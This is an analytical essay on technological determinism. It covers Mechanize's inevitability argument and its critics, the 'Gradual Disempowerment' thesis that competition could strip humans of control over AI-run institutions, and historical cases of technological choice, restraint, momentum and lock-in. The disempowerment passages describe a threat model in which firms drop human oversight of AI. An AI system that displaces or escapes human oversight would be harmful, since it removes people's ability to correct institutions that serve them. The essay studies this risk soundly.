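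Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism* answers the essay section by section. Barnett and colleagues list the wheel among the things that separate civilisations invented, but the Aztecs put wheels on toys and did not use them for transport. Historians often attribute this to a lack of suitable draught animals. Drago replies that people could have pushed handcarts, and that the Incas used llamas as pack animals. Whichever explanation is right, a society can know about a technology and still do without it. This refutes a strict law of convergence, but one exception does not refute the weaker claim Barnett and colleagues make, that societies develop "roughly the same technologies".

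*Human agency at stake*, a post by the user senyakk on the forum LessWrong, defended convergence by treating such gaps as delays. Cornelius Drebbel built a navigable submarine in 1620, but navies did not use submarines until almost two centuries later, when industry had caught up. But as Drago complained, no gap can count against the theory if a delay can last any length of time. For people living through it, a two-century delay also has about the same effect as refusing the technology.

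The next premise is that nobody can forgo a technology that offers a quick and overwhelming advantage. Barnett and colleagues use it to dismiss two counterexamples: nuclear power, which has good substitutes, and human cloning, which would take decades to bring benefits. Drago objects that they judge the size of the advantage after the event, by whether people adopted the technology. Someone could test the premise by estimating the advantages of many technologies beforehand, then counting how many of those with large advantages people refused. The essay gives examples on only one side and includes no such count.

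Drago's best example is renewable energy. Governments subsidised wind and solar power when it cost more than coal, and the cost fell as manufacturers made more of the equipment. Its later competitive advantage therefore came partly from the earlier decision to subsidise it. Dafoe is right that few technologies have two equally good paths, but in this case subsidies helped make the second path a good one.

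The last premise is that AI that replaces workers will outcompete AI that assists them. Barnett and colleagues compare a cleaner using a vacuum to a robot that cleans alone. The vacuum still needs one person in each room, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. The comparison is convincing for tasks where the person contributes only labour, but less so where the person also provides judgement or takes responsibility. Drago expects threatened workers to create a huge market for tools that keep them employable, and those tools to improve faster because more people will buy them. He relied partly on how badly AI agents performed in 2025, and that part of his case is weaker now that agents finish much longer tasks unaided. He also admits that the market would shrink if many of its customers had already lost their wages.

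Both sides have a commercial interest in the debate. The Mechanize essay ends with a job advertisement, and Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which builds AI models aligned to individual users. Drago asks why anyone needs to recruit engineers for something inevitable. The question is fair but does not refute the essay, because an outcome can be certain and still require people to bring it about. Mechanize could reply that if its own engineers declined the work, another company's would do it.

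Other critics accept much of the determinism but deny that it settles anything important. *Human agency at stake* grants that automation will come but argues that who will own it and benefit from it is still undecided. *Water Above the Ocean*, an essay by a self-described technodeterminist, notes that although water flows downhill, a lot of it sits in lakes and glaciers well above the sea. The same essay points out that America, Canada and India all became independent of Britain, but India's route displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. Anyone who speeds up a change gives society less time to prepare for it, and is responsible for that even if the change was coming anyway.

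The AI safety researcher Kulveit, in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, raised the more basic objection that Mechanize assumes humanity will remain as badly coordinated as it is now, while a civilisation able to act on shared intentions could choose its technologies. If so, Dafoe's mechanism would weaken too, because selection requires rivals who cannot hold each other to agreements. Kulveit sees a long trend towards better coordination, but it may take centuries, and the founders of Mechanize and many of their critics expect the automation much sooner.

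### Institutions that stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the most developed argument that competition could remove human control without anyone intending it. It starts from the observation that economies and governments serve people fairly well at present. This is partly because people deliberately influence them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because both need people. Firms need workers, who spend their wages as customers. In the United States, labour has received about 60 per cent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of the economy. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.

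If AI does the work more cheaply, firms and governments will need people less. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive this, and it could happen without any AI system plotting against anyone or even disobeying. Software can be copied for the price of the computers that run it, while a human expert takes years to train. A firm that keeps strict human oversight would probably lose ground to one that lets AI decide. Young people would have less reason to learn skills that AI may soon take over, so there would be fewer skilled people even before AI was ready to replace them.

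The obvious remedies may only shift the problem from the economy to politics. If a government taxed AI companies and paid every citizen an income, people could meet their basic needs, but they would depend on a state that no longer relied on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which are often less responsive to their citizens than states that must tax them. Companies enriched by AI can also spend money to change the laws meant to restrain them. People could stay comfortable but lose influence over the economy's direction or, in a worse outcome, become unable to afford land, energy or food.

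The comparison with oil states is suggestive, but not all of them fit it. Norway has lived partly on oil for half a century and remains a democracy, probably because it already was one when the oil arrived. Pensioners in rich countries do little paid work, yet governments treat them generously because they vote. These cases suggest that people can keep deliberate control over a government after it stops needing them economically, at least for some decades. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that Norwegians and pensioners both live in societies that still need human labour, so nobody has yet observed the condition that worries them, in which a society no longer needs it.

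*Who's in Charge?* (2026) links this argument to everyday use of chatbots. A person can keep making decisions while the values behind them come less and less from that person. If teams of people and AI worked this way and still outcompeted people working alone, more and more important work would express values that nobody quite held. In the benefits office, a caseworker who lets an AI assistant write his reasons might close more files than one who writes his own, and be promoted for it. The argument does not establish that such teams do outcompete people working alone.

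Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of this kind leave out most of what sociologists know about technical change. Nearly all the feedback in them makes matters worse. People appear as onlookers, although English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 to demand rules on AI. The scenarios also assume that AI will spread in much the same way everywhere, although the European Union, China and the United States already regulate it differently. Jedlička expects that fear of powerful AI could set off a political upheaval, or "social singularity", before the technology arrives. A prediction of disempowerment might then prove false because people who believed it acted to prevent it.

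This criticism is partly unfair. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss voting, strikes and regulation, and they propose ways to strengthen human control. They argue that these powers weaken as institutions come to need people less. Jedlička also grants that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, so the historical examples show that people resist, but not that they succeed. Even on Kulveit and colleagues' premises, though, resistance should work best early on, because a strike hurts an employer only while the employer still needs the strikers.

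Jedlička's argument about differences between countries is stronger. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a global, permanent loss of human influence, which requires every large region to follow the same path. Dafoe would answer that competition between regions would force them to do so. The disagreement is therefore about how strong that competition is.

### How strong competition has to be

Dafoe's premises require competition to be both intense and lasting. Suppose two firms of equal size differ only in that one pays people to review its AI's decisions. If skipping the review lets the other firm grow 2 per cent faster each year, it will take about 35 years to become twice as large as its rival. In that time, a court, a new law or a better product may well have changed the competition between them. If the difference is 20 per cent, it takes less than four years. An advantage for unsupervised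 AI is therefore not enough to show that supervision will disappear.

Some organisations barely compete. An applicant for rent support cannot take her claim to a different benefits office, and slow casework does not expose the country to invasion. The pressure on the office comes mainly from its budget, which ministers set, and from comparisons with other offices, which managers choose to make. An army facing an enemy with faster weapons has much less freedom. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that military competition has declined greatly in modern times, though he added that appeals to national security can still influence domestic politics. People should therefore be suspicious when a race between great powers is used to justify an office program.

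### Whether rivals can bind each other

Rivals often have a reason to agree on restraint, because they may all be worse off if they all abandon it. But such an agreement is hard to keep. Suppose two insurers each earn 10 if both review their AI's decisions, and 6 if neither does, because public trust falls. If only one drops the review, it earns 12 and the other earns 3. Whatever the other does, each insurer earns more by dropping the review (12 instead of 10, or 6 instead of 3), so both drop it and earn 6. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it is the simplest version of the trap in Dafoe's theory.

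A regulator can change the numbers by setting a penalty for dropping the review. If the expected penalty is more than 3, keeping the review becomes the better choice in either case. A regulator that catches only one offender in four has to set the penalty above 12 to get the same effect. Within a country, then, "our competitors would beat us" is often an argument for a common rule rather than proof that no rule is possible.

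States have no regulator above them, so they need another way to trust each other. In the interview, Dafoe described a proposal by the researcher Carl Shulman in which two rival powers would have their AI systems jointly build a third system. Each side would check that the new system had no hidden loyalty, and both would then let it make the decisions they could not trust each other to make. Wiblin was wary of plans that depend on solving a problem as old as history, and Dafoe agreed that nobody should count on it. The plan would also give up much of the human control that the race already threatens. Historical agreements between rivals are better evidence of what is possible, and the view that technology remains open to choice draws heavily on them.

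### Whether leaving people out wins

Kulveit and colleagues give reasons why firms with strict oversight would fall behind, such as the speed and scale of AI decisions, but they present no measurements comparing such firms with their rivals. How far a firm would fall behind depends on which errors its oversight catches and who pays for those it misses. Studies of AI agents that act with fewer human approvals provide evidence about the speed gained, but speed is only one part of the competitive effect.

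Suppose reviewing a file costs the benefits office £5 of a caseworker's time and catches a wrongful suspension in one file out of 50. If each uncaught error costs the office £400 in appeals and compensation, the review saves an average of £8 a file, more than it costs, and an office without it would be less competitive. But if the applicant bears the loss, by borrowing money or losing her home, the office saves £5 a file by leaving the caseworker out. The office uses the same program in both cases. The difference is in the law on who must pay for errors, which a legislature can change.

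The calculation also depends on how good the program is, so the case for competition may grow stronger as the program improves. If the caseworker catches a wrongful suspension in only one file out of 200, each review saves £2 on average and costs £5, even where the office pays for every mistake. An office that still wanted a person to read each file would need a reason other than its own costs, such as the applicant's right to have somebody consider her case.

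## The view that technology remains open to choice

Even an office that has to automate to keep up with others may have several suitable programs to choose from. Sociologists and historians who study such choices have found that technical merit alone seldom decides them. Their best-known theory, the social construction of technology, holds that social groups determine a technology's form through their interests and their interpretations of it.

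### How the bicycle got its shape

Pinch and Bijker (1984), in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, set out the theory using the Victorian bicycle. The standard machine of the 1870s was the Ordinary, or penny-farthing, whose rider sat above a huge front wheel and could easily be thrown over it. Pinch and Bijker argued that the direct progression histories often describe, from the Ordinary to the modern low-wheeled "safety" bicycle, appears only in hindsight. Such histories treat the designs in between as curiosities, but makers sold some of them commercially, while Lawson's Bicyclette, which looks like the ancestor of the modern machine, was a commercial failure.

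Their method begins with the relevant social groups, sets of people who share an understanding of what the bicycle is. These included makers, athletic young men, women who wanted to ride, and anti-cyclists, who threw stones and pushed sticks into the wheels. In 1885 a magazine assured a young woman that cycling was "not in itself sinful" and might be excusable if she had no other way to get to church.

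The next step is to show that these groups understood the same bicycle differently, which Pinch and Bijker call interpretive flexibility. Athletic young men liked the Ordinary partly because it was dangerous, while women and older riders considered the danger a defect. People can't say which design is best until they agree on what problem it should solve.

The argument ends with closure, when one design becomes "the bicycle" and people stop considering the others. Sometimes makers achieve this by persuading people that a problem has gone away, for instance by advertising a high-wheeled machine as perfectly safe. Sometimes people accept a design because it solves a different problem from the one its inventor had in mind. John Dunlop offered the air tyre as a cure for vibration. Sporting cyclists did not mind vibration, and many people thought the tyre ugly, but when riders with air tyres began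 to win races, the sporting cyclists accepted it as a way to go faster. Rosen (1993) writes in *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes* that the safety bicycle took nineteen years to settle into its final form.

The cycling historian Nick Clayton later disputed many of the details. Ahmed, Qureshi and Khan (2014) point out that the recumbent bicycle, whose rider leans back with the pedals in front, holds speed records in almost every category of cycling but has never gained general acceptance. That is a further difficulty, because if speed persuaded people to accept the air tyre, it should have helped the recumbent too. Recumbents failed to catch on partly because cycling's governing body excluded them from its races in 1934. The exclusion supports the idea that people decide what counts as a bicycle, but recumbents are also harder to see in traffic and usually cost more.

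Another weakness is that the theory doesn't explain why some groups have more influence than others. Klein and Kleinman (2002), in *The Social Construction of Technology*, argue that it needs an account of the larger structures that produce this inequality. In the invented benefits office, investigators see the risk score as a way to find fraud, caseworkers see it as a way to get through the queue, and applicants see it as the reason their rent is late. All three are relevant groups, but no applicant sits on the committee that buys the program.

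The theory is also better at explaining which bicycle design prevailed than why bicycles existed at all. Once industry could supply steel tube and good chains, somebody would probably have built something like the safety bicycle, and riders in many countries ended up with much the same machine. Dafoe expects choice to be visible in close studies and to fade over long periods, so he could accept this whole account.

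### Whether a bridge can have politics

Winner worried that people who explained a machine entirely by the groups behind it would stop paying attention to the machine. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), he argued that the physical form of things can itself give some people power over others, and can keep doing so long after the designers have left.

One of his examples is Cyrus McCormick II's harvesting machine factory in Chicago. In the mid-1880s, during a fight with the moulders' union, McCormick spent about $500,000 on new moulding machines. Unskilled men could run them, but they made worse castings at a higher cost than the old process. He abandoned them after three years, by which time the union was gone. The case is hard to square with Ellul's claim that the most efficient method prevails, unless breaking a union counts as efficiency.

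A design can shift power without anyone intending it. Researchers at the University of California developed a mechanical tomato harvester that cost more than $50,000, which only large growers could afford. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, although total production rose, and about 32,000 jobs had been lost by the late 1970s. Winner knew of nobody who thought these changes had been plotted.

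Winner's most famous example is also his least well supported. Robert Moses, who built many of New York's roads and parks, put about 200 low bridges over the parkways on Long Island. Winner, relying on Robert Caro's biography of Moses, wrote that Moses built them low to stop buses from bringing poor and Black New Yorkers to Jones Beach. Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, replied that Caro's evidence for the motive came from two interviews, that American parkways excluded buses anyway, and that other roads also led to the beaches.

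According to Planetizen's *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News*, the planning historian Thomas Campanella later compared the clearances of 20 bridges on Moses's Southern State Parkway with those of 20 bridges from the same period on other parkways, and found that Moses's were substantially lower. NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges* gives an average of 107.6 inches, a little under nine feet, for the eastbound side. The heights therefore need some explanation, but they do not establish the alleged motive. The ban on buses does not rule it out either, because a later official could repeal a ban quickly but would need years to raise 200 bridges. Still, the bridges can't have kept out many buses while the ban was in force.

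Winner's general point holds even without the Moses example. A flight of steps keeps out a person in a wheelchair whatever the architect intended, and Winner noted that disabled Americans had to organise before anyone began to rebuild such structures.

Winner also considered the stronger claim that some technologies require a particular kind of authority. He thought the atom bomb does, because no state can safely keep one without a strict chain of command. Solar power suits local control but does not require it. He left open whether railways and refineries need central management or merely suit it. People often blur this distinction when they defend an arrangement at work. A manager may say that the risk score requires a single threshold for the whole country, when it only makes a single threshold convenient.

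### What French telephone users did

Winner thought that people have by far the most freedom when they first introduce a technology, before money and habit make it hard to change. Andrew Feenberg was more hopeful about what users can do later. His main example is Teletel, a French network accessed through a small terminal called the Minitel. In *From Information to Communication*, Feenberg describes how the state telephone company gave the terminals away, starting with 4,000 in 1981 and passing five million within about ten years. Officials wanted to bring France into the information age and expected households to consult directories and databases.

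Most people used the network for little besides looking up telephone numbers. Then, in 1982, hackers turned the technical support channel of one information service into a way for users to send each other messages. The service's operators resisted feebly, then adopted the invention and made a fortune from it. Other services copied it, many of them for flirting under false names. In the summer of 1985 the traffic crashed the national data network and knocked banks and government agencies offline. Students used messaging to coordinate a national strike in 1986, and by 1987 it took up 40 per cent of the hours people spent on the domestic network.

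Teletel's users changed what the system was for without anyone in charge having planned it, but they had unusually favourable conditions. The terminals were free, the government let outside firms connect their own computers, and the telephone company shared the revenue with those firms. Prestel, the British equivalent, at first allowed no outside computers and attracted only 76,000 subscribers in its first five years. Teletel's owners also earned money from the change, whereas a caseworker who found an unofficial way to send doubtful scores back for checking would reduce the number of files closed, so his manager would have a reason to stop him. Feenberg acknowledged this imbalance in *Subversive Rationalization*, where he wrote that the people who run technical systems have far more control over daily life than political democracy does.

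### The machinist and the tape

In *Social Choice in Machine Design*, the historian David Noble (1979) studied a choice of this kind in the workplace. Machine tools, such as lathes, cut metal into parts. After the Second World War, engineers wanted these tools to run automatically and still make many different parts. Noble compared two ways of doing this.

General Electric and a few smaller firms developed record-playback in 1946 and 1947. A machinist made the first part by hand while a magnetic tape recorded the machine's movements, and playing back the tape produced identical parts, which multiplied the machinist's skill. Numerical control, which engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology demonstrated in 1952, was meant to do without that skill. A programmer started from the drawing, described the shape mathematically, worked out the path of the cutting tool, and broke it into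 hundreds or thousands of coded instructions.

Numerical control won with the help of public money. The US Air Force, which needed complicated parts for fast aircraft, spent at least $62 million on it between 1949 and 1959. At first, only one toolmaker invested its own money. In 1955, the Air Force committed to pay for more than 100 of the machines in its suppliers' factories, and for the suppliers to learn to use them. With such a customer, toolmakers had no incentive to produce a cheap version. Smaller firms, which made up 83 per cent of the metalworking industry in 1971, had trouble affording the machines.

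Noble argued that managers also preferred numerical control because it moved decisions from the shop floor to the office. In a 1984 interview with Multinational Monitor, he cited a study that put direct labour at about 10 per cent of production costs in metalworking, while 80 per cent of the engineering effort went into reducing it. He took this as a hint that managers wanted more than savings, though a firm might also have made this effort because it feared a shortage of machinists.

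His evidence about the Air Force is stronger than his evidence about motives. Record-playback worked, but it could only repeat what a machinist could do by hand, which was a real drawback for an air force that wanted cutters to move along as many as five axes. Some automated machine tool would probably have been developed anyway, but the military customer greatly affected which kind was developed, what it cost and who could buy it.

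The machines' effect on workers is also disputed. B. Kuttner, who ran a tool company in Michigan, wrote to the *New York Review of Books* that large aerospace plants of the sort Noble studied had fewer than 10 per cent of the machines. Most were in small workshops, where he thought they raised people's skills. James Fallows, who had reviewed Noble's later book, *Forces of Production*, admired the history but was not persuaded that automation almost inevitably deskills workers. If Kuttner was right, his account weakens the case for Noble's pessimism but supports Noble's theory that a machine's effects depend on the relative strength of managers and workers where they use it, and often differ from what its designers expected. Under that theory, the same machine could reduce workers' skills in an aircraft factory and raise them in a workshop.

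### Stopping a technology altogether

Choosing between two machine tools is easier than doing without either. The Luddites were English knitters, weavers and cloth finishers who tried to stop particular machines, or particular uses of them. They broke machines mainly between 1811 and 1813, and some employers in Nottinghamshire raised wages for a time. Parliament made machine-breaking a capital crime in 1812, the government sent thousands of troops, and the authorities at York hanged 17 men in January 1813. The Luddites delayed some machines by months or a few years. The government used force to defeat them, so their defeat doesn't show that the machines were inevitable, although people often cite it as proof that resistance is hopeless.

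English farm labourers had somewhat more success in 1830, when they broke threshing machines in the Swing riots. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé found that farmers did not go back to using the machines on the same scale. This was partly out of fear and partly because the machines had not saved farmers much money, since threshing by hand gave winter work to men whom the parish would otherwise have had to support.

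Political choices and cost both limited supersonic passenger flight. The US Congress stopped funding Boeing's supersonic airliner in 1971, after a campaign about noise and damage to the atmosphere and amid doubts that the aircraft would make money. In 1973 the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land. Britain and France built Concorde anyway and flew passengers in it from 1976 to 2003, but only their own national airlines operated it, because it burned a lot of fuel and could seldom use its speed over land. The American ban was still in force in June 2025, when President Trump ordered regulators to repeal it. Demand would have been higher without the ban, so the political and commercial causes are hard to separate.

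Choice played a larger part in limiting human germline editing, which makes changes to an embryo's DNA that later generations can inherit. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Dozens of countries prohibit the practice, and since 2015 the US Congress has barred the drug regulator from considering applications for it. But demand is also weak, since most couples at risk of passing on a disease can have their embryos tested and select a healthy one. By 2025 American start-ups were raising money to work on embryo editing, so the restraint may not last.

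Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, has collected many more cases. In *Paths Untaken* (2022), he notes that states abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had started or considered. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up "death dust", a weapon meant to scatter radioactive material. A Soviet committee cancelled an early national computer network. The reasons for stopping included fear of accidents, treaties, public pressure, expense and quarrels between departments. Maas argues that people underestimate how common restraint is because weapons that were used are much better known than weapons that were never built. People also tend to assume that an abandoned technology would never have worked.

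Maas is probably right about memory, but his collection can't be used to estimate how often restraint succeeds. He described it as about 160 candidate cases, many of which still needed analysis, and there is no matching count of technologies that people tried and failed to stop. Some of the causes he gives are also doubtful. He attributes the decline of early electric cars in America to a belief that petrol cars were more masculine, but the short range of their batteries explains it at least as well. He does not expect restraint to be easy for AI. In several of his cases, development was long and brought no profit until the end, or a single institution controlled the work. He finds these conditions weak or absent for AI.

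### The reply that restraint is cheap

A determinist can accept all these cases and answer that people give up only technologies they don't much need. Threshing machines saved little, Concorde lost money, and embryo selection does most of what embryo editing would do. This argument repeats Barnett and colleagues' premise that nobody can forgo a quick and overwhelming advantage.

A counterexample to this would be a state or firm that went without a technology for decades while a rival kept it, even though it could build and afford the technology and its own experts expected a large advantage from it soon. South Africa comes close, since it built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them around 1990, but the war on its borders was ending, so the bombs were losing whatever value they had. Sweden is a better case. In the 1960s it had the expertise to build a bomb and a nuclear-armed Soviet Union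 across the Baltic, but it gave up its programme and has done without a bomb ever since. The determinist can still say that Sweden quietly counted on American protection. That is plausible, but an ally's protection is a political arrangement, and if such arrangements can remove the advantage of a nuclear weapon, they can presumably do the same for less powerful technologies.

Determinists can also set aside awkward cases by counting only modern industrial societies. Maas objects to this in *No True Scotland*. He considers several definitions of a truly technological civilisation, such as one that built monuments, outlasted its neighbours or helped to bring about the industrial revolution, and finds that none draws a defensible line. If a civilisation is defined as a society that developed writing and roads, then it is trivially true that all civilisations developed them. That definition would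 also exclude Cahokia, a large and hierarchical Native American society on the Mississippi that had no writing.

Maas is right that the definition makes the claim circular, but Dafoe's theory does not need the definition. The theory predicts that societies will converge where competition is strong and diverge where it is weak, as it often was between distant peoples before modern transport. Cahokia is good evidence that more than one path can work, but weaker evidence that a society with powerful rivals nearby could stay on an unusual path today.

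The reply still leaves many choices open, because it applies only to technologies with a large advantage. Many decisions inside organisations are between options that differ only a little in cost, such as whether caseworkers see the full file before or after the score.

### When people believe they have no choice

Sally Wyatt, a scholar of technology, argued in 2008 that dismissing determinism as crude is not enough, because determinism helps to put technology beyond political control in public debate. Dotson (2015), in *Technological Determinism and Permissionless Innovation as Technocratic Governing Mentalities*, explains how this could work through a governing mentality, a set of largely unexamined assumptions that shapes what people regard as politically possible. If citizens and officials assume that technology follows its own course, they will think the government's job is to help everybody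 adapt. Nobody then tries to steer technology, so it develops without public direction, which seems to confirm the assumption. Dotson's example is the word "agribusiness", which American officials and companies used in the mid-twentieth century to present industrial farming as the inevitable next stage. This helped to justify the policies that brought industrial farming about.

False beliefs can stop a technology as well. According to Maas, people in England neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly thought Parliament had outlawed them. Beliefs about rivals can be especially powerful. Technology and Society describes the 1939 letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that enormously powerful new bombs might be possible, and pointed to German interest in uranium. The United States built the bomb to beat Germany to it, but Germany never made a sustained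 effort to build one.

Dotson's argument does not show that belief in inevitability is always false. The tide, for example, comes in whether or not people expect it to. Measuring how much the belief matters would require comparing similar places where people held different beliefs, which Dotson does not do. His argument is most convincing where the outcome depends directly on the believers' decisions, as it does in farm policy.

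The same dispute now appears in American politics. In October 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders released a video warning that AI could wipe out the working class, and proposed higher taxes on the rich and a 32-hour week with no loss of pay. Technology and Society criticized him for treating AI as a force from outside society that people can only adapt to. The criticism has some merit, since a shorter week would not change what companies build. But two months later Sanders called for a national moratorium on new data centres, which suggests he thinks society can do more than adapt.

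Luke Drago complains that Mechanize's founders use claims of inevitability to excuse people who choose to speed up harmful technologies. In *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, Eisikovits (2024) argues that companies selling AI gain when customers believe they have no alternative. He compares AI to smartphones, which seemed unavoidable until American school districts began banning them. The bans are narrow, since pupils still have phones at home, but they restored a choice that many teachers and parents thought they had lost.

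Local opposition to data centres has directly tested such beliefs. In October 2025 the former senator Kyrsten Sinema urged officials in Chandler, Arizona, to approve one. She told them that the federal government would soon take the decision away from them, so they should act while they could still influence the terms. Many residents objected, and in December the city council unanimously rejected the project. The council had the legal power to refuse and lost little by using it, though the developer could still look for a site in another town.

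## How a system in use becomes hard to change

The council in Chandler voted on a proposed data centre. If the centre had already been running, a vote to close it would have affected its workers, the city's tax income and every firm that stored files there. The historian Thomas Hughes studied how such differences arise in the electricity systems that Western countries built between 1880 and 1930. He argued that society shapes a technical system most strongly while the system is young, and that a mature system does more to shape society.

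### Momentum in the power industry

Hughes used "system" to mean the power stations and cables together with the companies, banks, regulators and engineering schools that kept them going. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020), a summary of his main book, quotes his view that historians could study all large-scale technology in this way.

London's electricity supply shows how society can influence a young system. Early in the twentieth century, greater London had 65 electrical utilities and 70 generating stations, which supplied current at ten different frequencies. Chicago had a single, much cheaper system with a few large stations. Hughes (1991), in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, ruled out poor engineering as the cause of the difference, because British engineers were well trained and could buy American and German machines. He instead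 traced it to Parliament, which from 1882 passed laws that kept electricity supply within the old boundaries of parishes and counties so that local governments could regulate it or buy it.

Electric power in the United States shows how a system gains influence of its own. Samuel Insull took over a small Chicago power company in 1892, when the city had about 20 competing suppliers, and by 1907 he had a near-monopoly. Hirsh and Sovacool explain in *Technological Systems and Momentum Change* that larger steam turbines produced cheaper power, so companies across the country kept ordering larger ones. An American household paid about 544 cents for a kilowatt-hour in 1892 and 10 cents in 1970, in 2004 prices. Cheap power encouraged people to buy appliances, which increased the demand for power. By the 1920s, a great many people had a reason to want the system to keep growing. Banks earned money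 by financing the stations, manufacturers earned money by equipping them, and universities had set up degrees to train the engineers.

Hughes called this technological momentum, a "mass of technological, organizational and attitudinal components" that tends to keep growing in the same direction. Managers add to it by favouring inventions that improve the existing system over ones that would make it unnecessary. They also try to gain control of anything outside the system that might disturb it.

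Hirsh and Sovacool conclude that regulation added to the momentum of the American power industry. As early as 1898, Insull argued for government regulation, which he expected to make his monopoly legitimate, reassure investors and stop cities from taking companies over. The state commissions that followed guaranteed the companies a nearly certain income. Legislators gave the commissions few resources to match the companies' lawyers, and hardly anyone complained while prices were falling. An overseer can therefore have legal powers for decades and still make a system harder to change.

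Momentum consists of what people have invested, learned and come to expect, although it is easy to mistake for the autonomy of technology. Because it comes from people, they can also break it, but Hughes thought this usually took "a confluence of contingency, catastrophe and conversion".

Something like that happened to the American power industry in the 1970s. Steam turbines had stopped becoming more efficient, and the largest units kept developing faults. The 1973 energy crisis made fuel more expensive, power companies asked for higher prices, and their customers turned against them. In 1978 Congress passed an energy law with an obscure provision that encouraged small plants producing both electricity and steam for factories. Many of these plants could compete with the big stations on cost, which led legislators to doubt that electricity had to be a monopoly, an effect hardly anyone had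 intended.

*Momentum*, an essay on Andrew Feenberg's website, therefore goes too far when it says there is "no way to go back" after a choice between technologies. But the industry's momentum had lasted for about half a century, and technical trouble had weakened it before Congress acted. *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline* (Sovacool, Lovell and Ting, 2018) extends Hughes's account to what happens after a system matures. Managers may rearrange it, opponents may challenge it, and it may eventually decline, as electric streetcars did in the United States and coal did in Britain. These cases illustrate the phases but don't show how long a typical system spends in each. Hughes also gave no unit for measuring momentum, so people may learn how much a system has only by trying to change it.

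### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the same difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that while a technology is new and people can still control it, they know too little about the harm it will do to justify stepping in. Once the harm is plain, "control has become costly and slow". His example was the car. Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* that in 1908 people could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but nobody could foresee the air pollution. Now anyone can measure the pollution, but so much depends on cars that change is difficult. Collingridge called this condition entrenchment.

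Collingridge's remedy was to make decisions that are easy to correct, since he did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he held that people should expect to be wrong. A decision is easy to correct, in his sense, if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little damage in the meantime, and they can undo the damage quickly and cheaply. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, describe the practical advice that follows. Planners should prefer many small units to a few large ones, choose options with low fixed costs, keep alternatives available, and go on monitoring a technology after it has become established. Long lead times and dependence on specialised infrastructure, both of which nuclear power has, are warning signs.

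Collingridge also described a trap he called the hedging circle. Planners fear an electricity shortage, so they forecast high growth in demand and build power stations to meet it. Consumers get used to the plentiful supply and use more, so the forecast appears to have been right. The benefits office could fall into the same trap by buying a program that can score far more claims than the office receives, in case claims increase. With capacity to spare, the office might begin scoring people who already receive support, then cite the program's heavy use as proof that it was needed.

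Croy objected that correctability costs money, and that people who can't predict how serious their mistakes will be can't tell how much to spend on it. Suppose the office could pay £60,000 a year to keep two caseworkers in practice at deciding claims without the program. If needing them and not having them would cost £600,000, the expense is worthwhile if the chance of that happening is more than one in ten each year. Collingridge denied that anyone could estimate such a chance for a new technology. Croy replied that ignorance comes in degrees, since people in 1990 could forecast the effects of the electric car far better than people in 1908 could forecast those of the car. He is surely right, and this makes the dilemma less severe for late buyers, because the fiftieth benefits office to install a scoring program can ask the other 49 what went wrong.

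Genus and Stirling also point out that Collingridge did not say how to identify the people a technology affects or how they could gain influence. Some of them may know about a harm long before the organisation does. A woman whose rent support has stopped knows it within days, while the head of service may first see the problem a year later in the figures for successful appeals.

### Arthur's model of increasing returns

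The economist Brian Arthur showed mathematically how people can become stuck with a technology even if nobody is defending it. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) models two technologies, A and B, that compete to replace an outdated one. People arrive one at a time, in random order. Each chooses whichever technology is worth more to them at that moment and keeps it. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, for example because its makers learn from experience how to improve it.

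Suppose that before anyone has adopted either, a person who prefers B values B at 10 and A at 6, and a person who prefers A values them the other way round. Each earlier adopter adds 0.5 to a technology's value. If A has 12 users and B has 10, a newcomer who prefers B gets 6 + 6 = 12 from A and 10 + 5 = 15 from B, so she chooses B. If A has 20 users and B still has 10, she gets 6 + 10 = 16 from A and 15 from B, and she chooses A against her own taste. She switches once A's lead is large enough to outweigh her preference:

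lead needed = preference gap ÷ gain per earlier adopter = 4 ÷ 0.5 = 8

Once A's lead exceeds 8, everybody chooses A, which increases the lead further, so nobody chooses B again. Before that point, the lead goes up or down by one at random, until eventually either A or B leads by more than 8. This takes 81 adopters on average, if people follow their natural preference when the two are equal in value. If each earlier adopter adds 1 instead of 0.5, the threshold falls to 4 and the average to 25 adopters.

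An observer who knows everyone's preferences still cannot predict the winner, because the outcome depends on the order in which people arrive. The winner may also be the worse technology, since B might have improved faster than A if more people had adopted it. Small incentives also stop working as the lead grows. When A leads by 20, it is worth 6 more than B even to a person who prefers B, so a subsidy of 5 for choosing B would not change that person's choice, and the subsidy required rises with every new adopter. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, concluded that standard taxes and subsidies cannot easily change such an outcome.

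These results depend on the model's assumptions that nobody waits, consults other people or owns either technology, and that the gains from adoption never run out. Arthur noted that if the gains level off, both technologies can survive. Lock-in does not occur if a technology becomes less attractive as it spreads, as hydroelectric power does once engineers have used the best dam sites.

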